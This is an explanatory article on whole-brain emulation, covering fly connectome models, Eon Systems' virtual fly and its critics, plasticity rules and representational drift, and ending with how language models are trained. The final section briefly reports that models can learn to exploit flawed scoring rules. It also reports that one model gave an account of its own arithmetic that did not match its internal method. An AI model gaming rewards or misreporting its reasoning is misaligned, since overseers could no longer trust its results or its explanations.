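Both the wiring and the training were necessary. With the real wiring and random settings, the network was good at predicting whether a neuron prefers bright or dark, but poor at predicting which direction it prefers. Training worked badly when the researchers supplied only the average connections between neuron types.

### Similar wiring, different responses

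Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin at Stanford recorded from another sample of the fly's visual neurons and found less agreement. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that many models assume a large neuron responds to a proportionally large part of the scene, but the real neurons didn't follow this rule. Cell types that shared some wiring, such as input from the same type of neuron, did not necessarily respond alike. Clandinin concludes that models based only on a connectome can give a sketch of what a region does but are unreliable about single neurons.

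Sharing one input is a loose standard of similarity, since the two neurons might differ in all their other inputs. A model of the whole network takes those other inputs into account, so the finding doesn't directly contradict Lappalainen and colleagues. It is a bigger problem for inferring how an unrecorded neuron behaves from a better-known neuron with similar wiring.

The fly connectomes also omit electrical synapses, pores that let current pass directly between neurons. Eve Marder, who studied the lobster's stomach circuit, told The Transmitter that models without these synapses probably miss many parallel routes.

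### When wiring leaves activity undetermined

A small example shows how two identical wiring diagrams can behave differently. Suppose a neuron excites itself through a loop. Let r be its activity, w the strength of the loop and g the neuron's sensitivity to input:

τ dr/dt = −r + g w r

If it starts with activity r₀ and then receives nothing from outside, the solution is:

r(t) = r₀ e^(−(1 − gw)t/τ)

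With a time constant τ of 20 milliseconds and gw equal to 0.9, the activity fades over about 200 milliseconds. If the sensitivity is 10% higher, so that gw is 0.99, the activity lasts ten times as long. If it is a little higher still, the activity grows instead of fading. A connectome gives a rough estimate of w but not of g, so we can't use it to predict which of these will happen.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the problem in larger networks in a 2025 Nature Neuroscience paper. They used an artificial "teacher" network to represent a real brain. A "student" network had the same connections, and training adjusted the unknown properties of its neurons. The student often learned the teacher's task even though its neurons' activity was quite different from the teacher's. When the researchers also trained the student to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons,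 the activity of its other neurons usually matched too. The number of recordings needed depended mainly on how many independent patterns the activity contained, and much less on the number of neurons.

This is encouraging for emulation because it suggests modellers may not have to record every neuron. But the student had a perfect connectome and the right kind of equation for each cell, and modellers of real brains have neither.

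A model of the fly's sense of smell provides a real example of a loop producing too much activity. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) gave a newer fly connectome the same settings that Shiu and colleagues had used. In living flies, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which store memories of smells. In the model, each of two test odours activated 68% of them, and the activity then continued without any odour because two groups of neurons excited each other too strongly. When the researchers cut one set of connections in this loop to 15% of the strength implied by the synapse count, the activity fell to about the level seen in living flies.

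A large neuron called APL normally keeps Kenyon cells quiet, but the software that predicts a neuron's neurotransmitter from its image misclassified APL as excitatory, which made the problem worse. Changing APL to inhibitory reduced the activity, but not by enough.

### A map from the brain to the legs

The map behind Shiu's model covers the fly's brain but not its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. The proboscis was a convenient test because its motor neurons are in the brain. The motor neurons for the legs are in the nerve cord, so the model can produce a command to walk but can't simulate how the six legs carry it out.

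In September 2026 an international team published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that the map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour to reconstruct. *A connectomics milestone*, from Google Research, one of the partners, calls it the largest brain map to date. Minnick and colleagues used another map, of a female's brain and nerve cord. Researchers can now follow a path in a single animal from its eyes to its leg muscles.

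Just under 5% of the neurons in the male fly's brain are either unique to males or differ in form from the female's. These neurons are concentrated in regions that help the fly choose what to do, and they connect so widely that 12% of neurons show differences in wiring. An emulation could therefore get 95% of the neurons right and still get courtship wrong.

### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly walking across sand, stopping to clean itself and eating a piece of banana. Flickering dots beside it depicted a fly's brain. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The announcement, reprinted in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, said the brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure probably comes from the test of 106 cell types,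 which concerned a single movement of the proboscis.

A few days later the company published a careful technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 modelling study, had joined Eon, and the virtual fly's brain is mainly his model. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published simulation with 87 joints based on X-ray scans of a real fly. The system repeats four steps:

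1. **Sensory input.** Events in the virtual world activate chosen sensory neurons. Touching sugar activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates neurons that detect movement of the antennae.
2. **Brain model.** The network of roughly 140,000 neurons runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
3. **Output neurons.** The program reads a few neurons that the team picked by hand. DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, oDN1 sets forward speed, and other neurons start grooming or feeding.
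4. **Movement.** Ready-made controllers turn these signals into movements of the joints. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

In a real fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon Systems uses only a few of them, which it compares to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. You can predict a lot about where a car will go from those controls without modelling the engine. The company also fed in activity from the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues, but calls this somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on the simulated fly's behaviour.

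Accounts differ on whether Eon used reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error to earn a higher score. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* says that Eon used it to connect the parts. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* instead contrasts Eon with projects that rely on it. Eon says it chose the links between brain and body by hand and, for walking, used slightly modified NeuroMechFly controllers that had been trained to copy the movements of real flies (imitation learning). It mentions reinforcement learning only as a method that others use or that could set the links in future.

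The accounts may partly agree, since programmers often use reinforcement learning to train controllers that imitate animals. Outsiders couldn't check this, because Eon had released neither a paper nor its code when it made the claim. In every account, the ability to walk comes from the controllers, with no claim that Eon trained the brain model itself.

### The critics and the company's reply

Some of the strongest criticism came from people who want brain emulation to succeed. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a Substack post, points out that Eon's model lacks the nerve cord's roughly 15,000 neurons, which coordinate the legs in a real fly. It argues that the connectome could be replaced by a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward, and that the video would look much the same.

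*No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, published by the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, adds that a body with built-in walking skills can hide a brain model's mistakes. If the model sends a badly timed signal, the body's controller still produces a tidy step. The virtual world was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

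A virtual fly can look lifelike without any brain model. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks, flies and steers by sight. Its controller is an artificial neural network that learned to imitate real flies.

Andregg answered that there are different levels of uploading. The Substack post replies that Shiu's brain model would then already have been a partial upload in 2024, before Eon gave it a body. Shiu conceded more, telling The Transmitter that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon's technical account also warns against treating the fly as proof that wiring alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour.

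The critics are right about the word "upload". Eon's engineers did something useful by connecting a brain model to a body in a working loop, and the path from sugar to feeding follows real fly wiring. But the earlier study had already shown that path. To show that the connectome mattered to the new behaviour, Eon would have had to scramble it and test whether the fly still found its food.

### The digital sphinx

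Bingni Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington made the critics' point with an experiment. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, they released a virtual animal with a worm's connectome and a fly's body. eLife published the paper, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), with reviews in August.

The animal had four parts, of which the researchers trained only one.

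| Part | How it works | Trained? |
|---|---|---|
| Fly body | Physics simulation with 42 leg actuators and 148 sensors | No |
| Link from body to worm | Mixes the sensor signals at random and sends them to 82 sensory neurons | No |
| Worm network | 302 neurons, with strengths from synapse counts and signs from each neuron's chemical | No |
| Motor decoder | Artificial network that turns the worm's motor-neuron activity into forces on the fly's legs | Yes |

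Reinforcement learning trained the decoder to match the leg movements of real flies. The resulting walk was highly realistic, with natural joint angles and coordination between the legs. A fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has neurons in total.

To move the legs correctly, the decoder needs to know how far each leg has got through its stride. The body's sensors already report this. The worm network passes on a scrambled version, and the decoder probably learns to unscramble it. In symbols, let s be the sensor signals, h the state of the worm network and a the forces on the legs:

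h(t+1) = F(h(t), P s(t))
a(t) = D(h(t))

F is the worm's wiring, P is the random mixing and D is the decoder. Training changes only D. As long as h still carries enough information about the legs, D can learn to produce walking, whichever animal F came from.

Brunton and colleagues say a randomly connected network would do just as well, but they didn't test this, and a reviewer asked them to. Another reviewer noted that worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring may have contributed a useful rhythm. A third suspected that the same result would be harder to get with behaviour such as navigating by sight. These are fair doubts about how far the result extends, but one clear case is enough to show that a lifelike walk doesn't validate the brain model behind it.

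Suppose E is the observation that a virtual fly walks realistically. How much E should raise our confidence in its brain model depends on this ratio:

P(E | the model is accurate) / P(E | the model is wrong)

A capable decoder will probably produce good walking in both cases, which would make the ratio close to 1. Even a realistic video would then give us almost no evidence about the brain model.

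### A fly with no trained parts

Minnick and colleagues avoided this problem by building an embodied model whose interface does not learn. They connected their network of brain and nerve cord to the NeuroMechFly body using one fixed rule for the senses and another for movement. Twenty virtual flies, each with different random input, searched nine arenas containing 32 odour sources in all. They repeated the experiment with the wiring shuffled so that every neuron kept the number and signs of its connections but had different partners.

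| Version | Average number of sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.80 |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 |

The mushroom body is the region that contains the Kenyon cells. A control that keeps the connection counts is stricter than the one Shiu and colleagues used, which shuffled all the connection strengths. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that connection counts and strengths largely govern a fly larva's overall response, while the exact wiring determines where input goes.

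But the brain model did less of the navigating than these scores suggest. A hand-written rule compared the odour on the fly's left and right and turned the body accordingly. The connectome gave that rule only one number, which set how strongly the odour attracted or repelled the fly. When the researchers fixed the number at roughly its normal value in a simpler arena, flies with no mushroom body reached all three sources, and flies with shuffled wiring reached an average of 2.55. So the real wiring correctly made the odour attractive, but the experiment doesn't show that the wiring can steer a fly.

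Tests of the network without the body are more revealing. The researchers chose 15 pathways whose effects biologists already know, and wrote down what would count as success before running the model. Seven passed, and a pathway generally did so if it supplied at least 2% of its target's input synapses.

Some of the failures had clear causes. In a real fly, the giant fibre neuron triggers an escape jump, partly through electrical synapses. The connectome doesn't include these, so the model's jump muscle got no signal until the researchers added a connection by hand. The steering neuron DNa02 turned the virtual body the wrong way when the rest of the network was quiet. In a living fly, it shortens the steps of the legs on one side, but a quiet network doesn't produce any steps. Finding specific faults like these is more useful than learning that a virtual fly walks convincingly, because modellers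 can fix them one at a time.

### Tests a wrong model would fail

As Carboncopies points out, a program that finds its way through a maze has succeeded whatever method it used, but an emulation also has to match what happens inside the animal. This makes emulation harder to check and means researchers need a great deal of biological data even after they have built one.

The easiest test is to replace the brain model and keep everything else the same. Researchers can swap in a shuffled connectome, a random network or a short script, retraining any trained parts each time. If the virtual animal performs just as well, its behaviour is not evidence for the original brain model.

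Interfering with single neurons is a more demanding test of a model. Modellers can predict what will happen when they silence or activate a neuron, then check the prediction in living animals, as Shiu and colleagues did for the fly's proboscis. The worm measurements from Randi and colleagues allow thousands of such comparisons.

Researchers should also compare activity inside the model with recordings from the animal, including when it isn't doing anything in particular. Carboncopies suggests checking whether a virtual fly has the same internal compass as a real one. The compass should work without anyone programming it in.

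The same input should also have different effects at different times. A thirsty fly extends its proboscis to water, but neither Shiu's model nor Eon's virtual fly simulates thirst. Hunger, arousal and earlier experience also affect a fly's responses, and Eon Systems says its model largely lacks them.

No model should have to match an animal perfectly, because animals don't match one another, and a single worm neuron can respond differently to the same pulse on different trials. A reasonable score would be:

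score = (agreement between model and animal) / (agreement between two animals)

If recordings from two flies correlate at 0.6 and the model's activity correlates with a fly's at 0.54, the model scores 0.9. This scoring method follows Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that an emulation's errors should be smaller than the brain's own variation.

That score would be enough for a model of flies in general. To claim they had copied a particular fly, researchers would have to show that the model resembles that fly more than it resembles others. For example, the model might avoid an odour that only that fly had learned to avoid. Nobody tested the flies used for the existing whole-brain maps in this way while they were alive, so models built from those maps can't be compared with the original animals' behaviour on such tests.

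## How brains learn and store memories

A fly that has learned to avoid an odour may go on avoiding it for days. Most current brain models, including the fly models of Shiu and Eon, could not learn this because their synapses keep the same strengths for as long as the model runs. Such a model has a state x, made up of voltages and other fast variables, and a set of synaptic strengths w that never change:

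x(t+1) = f(x(t), I(t), w)

Suppose modellers give one copy of the model an odour and an electric shock, and leave a second copy alone. The copies will differ briefly, but once the activity dies down they will be in the same state, and they will respond identically to the odour from then on. A loop of neurons can hold some information by keeping itself active, as the fly's compass does, but the information is lost when something interrupts the activity. For lasting memories, the model needs a second equation:

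w(t+1) = w(t) + h(w(t), x(t), m(t))

Here m stands for the neuromodulators present, and h is the plasticity rule.

A human emulation without this second equation would be worse off than Henry Molaison, who lost much of both hippocampi (structures that help form new memories) in an operation for epilepsy in 1953. He could hold a conversation and remember his childhood, but he forgot people minutes after meeting them. Unlike the emulation, he could still improve with practice. Over several days he got better at tracing a shape in a mirror, though he did not remember practising.

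Modellers have practical reasons for leaving plasticity out. A connectome gives them one set of connections but no information about how the strengths change, and updating trillions of synapses takes extra computing. A bad rule for changing synapse strengths can also ruin a network that works well with fixed synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that if synapses strengthen whenever two neurons are active together, their strengths grow without limit unless modellers add something to stabilise them.

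### Plasticity from milliseconds to weeks

Several kinds of change go on in a brain at once, and they overlap in time.

| Kind of change | Timescale | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term plasticity | Milliseconds to seconds | A synapse runs low on neurotransmitter, or briefly releases more than usual |
| Long-term strengthening or weakening | Starts within seconds or minutes, lasts hours or longer | A synapse gains or loses receptors and changes size |
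| Change in excitability | Minutes to days | Altered ion channels make a neuron fire more or less readily |
| Homeostatic plasticity | Hours to days | A neuron scales its inputs up or down to keep its firing within a normal range |
| Structural plasticity | Days to weeks | Neurons grow new synapses and remove old ones |

Modellers can describe short-term plasticity fairly well. In one common model, a synapse is a store that each spike partly empties and that then refills. But these changes fade within seconds, so they can't hold a lasting memory.

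Lasting memories also don't depend on continuous electrical activity. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) cites operations in which surgeons cool a patient and stop the circulation, which can silence the brain's electrical activity, yet patients keep their long-term memories. Drugs that block protein production disrupt a memory if an animal receives them during training or soon after, but don't affect recall if it receives them six or more days later. This helps the case for emulation, because a scan can record a stable physical change but not a pattern of activity.

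Researchers are less sure what the change looks like. NIMH, the US mental health institute, describes a study in which a team at Scripps Research labelled the neurons that were active while mice learned, then reconstructed their connections with an electron microscope about a week later. The labelled neurons' output fibres had more of an unusual type of synapse that contacts several neurons at once. Contrary to the slogan "neurons that fire together wire together", the labelled neurons were not especially likely to connect to one another.

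### Spike-timing-dependent plasticity

The slogan comes from an idea that the psychologist Donald Hebb published in 1949. He proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them gets stronger. The best-known formula for this is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP. In the standard version, which *Dual Coding with STDP in a Spiking Recurrent Neural Network Model* uses as its starting point, the change depends on s, the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's spike:

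Δw = A₊ e^(−s/τ₊) if s > 0

Δw = −A₋ e^(s/τ₋) if s < 0

A₊ and A₋ are the largest possible changes from one pair of spikes, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect shrinks as the time between the spikes grows.

Suppose a synapse has a strength of 0.5, both maximum changes are 0.01, and both time constants are 20 milliseconds. If the sending neuron fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving one, the strength rises by 0.01 × e^(−10/20), or about 0.006, to 0.506. If the neurons fire in the opposite order with the same gap, the strength falls to 0.494. Experimenters usually repeat a pairing dozens of times to get a clear effect.

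STDP has trouble linking events that are further apart. If an animal hears a rustle and a predator attacks two seconds later, the same formula multiplies the maximum change by e^(−100), which is effectively zero. *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* raises this objection to millisecond-scale learning rules in general, since natural behaviour unfolds over seconds to minutes. Simple STDP also fails to reproduce the effects of firing rates and bursts, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, though more elaborate versions do better.

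### Behavioural-timescale plasticity

Researchers found a different learning rule by studying place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. They recorded from single cells while mice ran laps on a treadmill, and found that a silent cell could gain a place field in one lap. The trigger was a plateau potential, a large, prolonged rise in voltage that begins in the dendrites. The plateau potential strengthened synapses that were active up to several seconds before or after it, even if they had not helped cause it. Neuroscientists call this behavioural-timescale synaptic plasticity, or BTSP.

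Faster mice got wider place fields, as expected if the learning rule works over seconds, because a faster mouse covers more ground in that time. If the rule worked over milliseconds, speed should make almost no difference. In slices of brain tissue, pairing an input with a plateau potential five times roughly tripled the strength of the synapses if the two coincided. For inputs that came first, the effect faded with a time constant of about 1.3 seconds. An input two seconds before the plateau would therefore get about a fifth of the full effect, whereas under STDP it would get none.

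BTSP differs from STDP in more than speed. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity* explains that the change in a synapse depends on when an input arrives relative to a gating signal from another brain region, not on when the receiving neuron spikes. To use the rule, modellers would also have to model those gating signals correctly.

In *Synaptic plasticity rules driving representational shifting in the hippocampus*, Madar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested which rule better explains why place fields in living mice often shift a little from lap to lap. They measured these shifts in 2,235 fields from CA1, an area of the hippocampus, and then simulated place cells with each rule. At realistic firing rates, STDP hardly moved the fields. At unrealistically high rates, it moved them consistently backwards, but never as fast as some real fields move, and never forwards, as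 real fields occasionally do. BTSP matched the data much better. In CA3, the neighbouring area that supplies much of CA1's input, BTSP seemed to happen less often and take a somewhat different form, so modellers may need different rules even within the hippocampus.

### Why the rules are hard to find

Researchers can't examine an animal's synapses in full detail both before and after it learns something, because the electron microscopy needed for that detail destroys the tissue. Light microscopes can follow some synapses in a living mouse for weeks, but they don't show most of the wiring and chemistry needed to interpret a change. Researchers can also compare trained animals with untrained ones, but they then have to separate the effects of learning from differences between individuals.

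Much of what neuroscientists know about plasticity therefore comes from brain slices. Experimenters stimulate slices in regular, repeated patterns, while activity in a living brain is irregular and neuromodulator levels keep changing, so findings from slices may not explain how a living brain learns. For example, researchers have studied STDP in slices since the 1990s, but if Madar and colleagues are right, it is too weak at natural firing rates to explain how place fields move.

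Recordings from living animals don't settle which rule synapses follow either, because different rules can produce the same data. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* reports that a plateau potential strengthens weak inputs and weakens strong ones, and proposes a rule in which whether a synapse strengthens or weakens depends on its current strength. Madar and colleagues got the same pattern from a rule that only strengthens synapses, combined with a homeostatic process that limits their total strength.

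For example, suppose two synapses have strengths of 2 and 8, and the neuron keeps their total at 10. A plateau potential adds 3 to each, giving 5 and 11. The neuron then scales both down until they total 10 again, which leaves about 3.1 and 6.9. The weak synapse has become stronger and the strong one weaker, though the plateau itself weakened nothing. Someone who saw only the strengths before and after could not distinguish this rule from one in which the plateau directly weakens strong synapses. An emulation's builders would need to know which rule applies, because the two will give different results if, for example, illness or a drug slows the homeostatic scaling.

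The many plasticity rules may be versions of one mechanism. *The calcitron* describes a simple model neuron in which the calcium level at each synapse determines whether that synapse strengthens or weakens. Changing how much calcium each kind of signal contributes lets the model reproduce many known plasticity rules, including a simplified form of BTSP. If real neurons work this way, modellers could replace a long list of rules with a few numbers for each type of synapse, though they would still have to measure those numbers.

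### Representational drift

The group of neurons that represents a familiar place can change gradually, which neuroscientists call representational drift. Live Science's *Memories aren't static in the brain* describes a 2013 study in which researchers followed cells in the hippocampus while mice returned to a familiar environment over several weeks. Some cells responded every time, but any two sessions had only about 15 to 25% of their active place cells in common. These shared cells were still enough to work out where a mouse was. Neuroscientists had long assumed that once an animal knew a place or a task well, the same neurons would represent it each time.

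Laura Driscoll and colleagues found something similar in the parietal cortex of mice that had already learned to run a T-shaped maze almost perfectly. The positions in the maze at which each neuron was most active gradually changed, according to *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*. A program trained on one day to read the neurons' activity did worse and worse on later days, although the mice performed as well as ever.

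Neural responses drift less in some parts of the brain. *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* lists the neural activity behind learned movements and the preferred angles of visual neurons among the more stable examples. Responses to smells in the olfactory cortex drift steadily, but *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* notes that smelling an odour every day halves the rate of drift for that odour.

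Some of what researchers measure as drift comes from changes in the animal's behaviour. A mouse that is sleepier or runs less than it did last week will have different brain activity for that reason alone, and *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* argues that such differences affect the whole brain. The most careful test of this explanation, reported in *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025), used virtual reality to give mice the same surroundings each day and still found drift. Differences in surroundings or behaviour had no detectable effect on the rate of drift. Of 391 place cells identified on the first day, only 164 had the same place fields on the fifth, according to IFLScience. So behaviour can't explain all of the drift, at least in the hippocampus.

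Researchers agree less about why drift happens. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* summarises theories that attribute it to noisy learning, a slow search for more efficient patterns, or new memories overwriting parts of old ones. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* proposes a mechanism that requires no change in synapses. The overwriting theory suggests that extra new experiences should speed up drift, but *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift* reports that they slow it down.

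GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025), in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, found that inhibiting certain cells in the dentate gyrus, a region that feeds into the rest of the hippocampus, markedly reduced drift in CA1. They also found that drift happens mostly around the transitions between episodes. This is hard to explain if drift is only random wear. It fits better with a suggestion mentioned in *Memory engram stability and flexibility* that drift helps the brain tell apart similar experiences from different times, but nobody has shown that animals use it that way.

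A memory can survive drift. Suppose a later neuron responds to the summed activity of two others, r₁ + r₂. If r₁ falls from 1 to 0 while r₂ rises from 0 to 1, the sum is still 1, so the later neuron responds as before. If drift does change the sum, the later neuron can adjust its synapses to compensate, provided the change is slow enough.

Drift makes the timing of recordings important for emulation. A scan captures every region at the same moment, so the neurons holding a memory will still match the neurons that read it. But if more than half of a mouse's place cells can change their fields in five days, modellers should not fit a scan to recordings from a month earlier. A running emulation's learning rule also has to reproduce both the drift and the adjustments that compensate for it, because drift alone would gradually erase the emulation's memories.

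### What neuroscientists think memories are made of

Neuroscientists disagree about whether a lasting memory consists of fixed synapses or a changing group of neurons, as The Transmitter's *What makes memories last* describes. A 2016 review claimed a "clear consensus" that memories are stored in particular sets of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues tested whether this consensus existed by surveying neuroscientists between August and October 2024.

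The survey went by email to 305 researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and to 4,125 people listed in the abstracts of Cosyne, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Responses came from 33 of the memory experts and 279 of the Cosyne group, or 12.1% and 7.3% of the working addresses, but only 230 people finished the survey.

Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details. A majority also thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require measuring the types and locations of individual molecules, at least in some cases. The two answers are compatible, because a synapse's strength depends partly on its receptors, which electron microscopes don't show. A wiring diagram alone may therefore not be enough to read a memory. Most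 respondents agreed that the arrangement of atoms within molecules could be ignored, but they reached no consensus on what matters between that level and structures about 500 nanometres across.

The survey then asked about a brain preserved with aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue with chemicals and then stores it at a very low temperature. Respondents were to assume that the procedure had worked perfectly. Their median estimates were:

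- a 41% chance that someone could in theory decode at least some long-term memories from the brain;
- a 40% chance that someone could in theory build an emulation with the animal's memories, using recordings from other members of its species;
- a 62% chance of the same if researchers had also recorded from that animal's own brain cells.

The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so perhaps hardly anyone holds the middling view that the first figure suggests. For human brains, the 40% figure is the more relevant of the two emulation estimates, because nobody can record most of their neurons.

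Respondents also gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation would exist. The table shows the median answers.

| Animal | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are rough. Respondents chose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125, so the median for humans could not have fallen in between. The survey also set a high standard, requiring an emulation's behaviour to be indistinguishable from the original's.

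Most respondents came from computational neuroscience, and people in other fields might answer differently. The memory experts' median estimate of the chance of decoding memories was 30%, against 50% for the Cosyne group. The gap was not statistically significant, but with so few experts the survey could easily have missed a real difference. All three authors work on brain preservation or argue for it, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. As a precaution, their invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so emulation enthusiasts had no special reason to reply.

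### How accurate the learning rules must be

Small errors in a learning rule can matter because they accumulate. If a faulty rule makes synapses grow 0.1% stronger each day than they should, they will be 44% too strong after a year. A self-exciting circuit, like the one whose activity faded when gw was 0.9, could fail much sooner. The faulty rule would raise gw to 0.99 in about 95 days and past 1 about ten days later, after which activity would grow instead of fading.

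Drugs give some idea of what milder errors might do. Someone who has taken a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, may hold a normal conversation and later not remember it. SSRI antidepressants begin to act on synapses within hours but usually take weeks to improve mood, perhaps partly because of slow changes in plasticity. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might likewise pass every test on its first day, then become more anxious or forgetful over the following months. Its builders would struggle to tell whether the rules were the cause, because people change over months too.

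On the other hand, real brains have ways of limiting such errors. Let d be the percentage by which a synapse is too strong, b the error that the faulty rule adds each day, and k the fraction of the excess that homeostatic plasticity removes each day:

d(t+1) = d(t) + b − k d(t)

If b is 0.1 and k is 0.05, the excess levels off at b/k, or 2%, however long the emulation runs. Activity in the self-exciting circuit would then last only about 22% longer than it should. The modellers would still have to know the right level for each neuron to return to.

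Other evidence suggests that an emulation could learn competently with approximate rules. People inherit different versions of the genes involved in learning, yet nearly everyone learns. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity* gives each synapse only two possible strengths, but its network can still store a pattern after one exposure and later recall the whole pattern from part of it. Ordinary AI learns a great deal with training methods that few neuroscientists think the brain uses. None of this suggests that the emulation would learn the same things from an experience as the person it was copied from.

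How accurate the learning rules must be therefore depends on what the emulation is for. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines copies that run for a few hours to do one task and then stop. An employer could restart such a worker from the same saved state every morning, so its learning rules would only have to stay accurate for a day. Someone who hopes to live on as an emulation needs rules that stay accurate for decades. Researchers could check a day's learning against a real mouse, but mice live only two or three years, so researchers couldn't use them to check forty years of learning.

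## What ordinary AI turned out to require

An emulation has to learn by the same rules as the brain it copies, but ordinary AI can use any learning rule that works. The main rule in use today is simpler than most proposed for the hippocampus. Large language models, such as Claude and GPT, are the most capable systems engineers have built with it.

### How engineers make a language model

Engineers start with a huge collection of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They also choose the network's structure, nearly always a transformer, in which each token draws information from earlier ones through many layers. The weights start out random. Training then repeats four steps:

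1. The network reads some text and gives every possible next token i a score z_i. A formula turns the scores into probabilities: p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j).
2. A program measures the error, or loss, as L = −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that really came next.
3. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how much the loss would change if each weight w changed slightly.
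4. Every weight moves a small step in the direction that reduces the loss: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the network scores both at 0. Each then has a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. The slope of the loss is −0.5 for the right token's score and 0.5 for the wrong one's. With a step size of 0.2, the scores become 0.1 and −0.1, the right token's probability rises to 0.55, and the loss falls to 0.60. In a real network, training changes the scores indirectly, by adjusting the weights that produce them, and it does so over trillions of tokens.

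These steps include no rules for grammar, geography or arithmetic. But a network that can multiply will predict what follows "7 × 8 =" better than one that can't, so training favours weights that let the network multiply.

Engineers call this stage pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss measures how well the raw network compresses the information in text. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants mostly in a later stage, reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem several times, a checker scores the answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A common version of the rule is:

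Δw = η Σ (r_k − r̄) ∂ ln p_k / ∂w

Here r_k is the reward for answer k, r̄ is the average reward, and p_k is the probability the model assigned to that answer. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer gets a push of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, nothing changes, so engineers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

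The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how much this stage can do. It rewarded a pretrained model only for correct final answers in the required format, and gave it no examples of good reasoning. The model's score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its answers got longer, and it began to check its work and backtrack when a method failed, though nobody had programmed it to.

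### A short recipe with a complicated product

nanoGPT, a teaching program by Andrej Karpathy, defines a transformer in about 300 lines of code and trains it in about 300 more. That is enough to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A trained model is far larger than the code that produces it. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, and nobody can say what most of them do, even though they are free to download.

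Researchers have worked out some of what goes on inside such networks. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's smaller models adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and the model combined the two results to get 95. This method is more complicated than a pocket calculator's, and no engineer would have designed it. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers reported that their methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

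Building a leading model takes much more than the 600 lines of code in nanoGPT. Companies also write software to filter text and to coordinate thousands of chips. Reinforcement learning adds more work. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic runs thousands of environments, which are sets of tasks with a way of scoring attempts. If a scoring rule is flawed, a model can learn to raise its score instead of doing the task. These environments are a little like the separate, carefully made parts that Hanson expected AI to need. But the people who write them only have to recognise success, which usually takes much less understanding than explaining how to achieve it.

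### Where this leaves Hanson's argument

In his post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggested that people who expected AI soon saw intelligence as essentially simple. He was right that a system able to do many different things would be complex, but he overlooked the possibility that a fairly simple method could produce it. Engineers found a training method that produced the algorithms, so his premise that people must understand a skill well enough to write a replacement for it was false for a wide range of skills.

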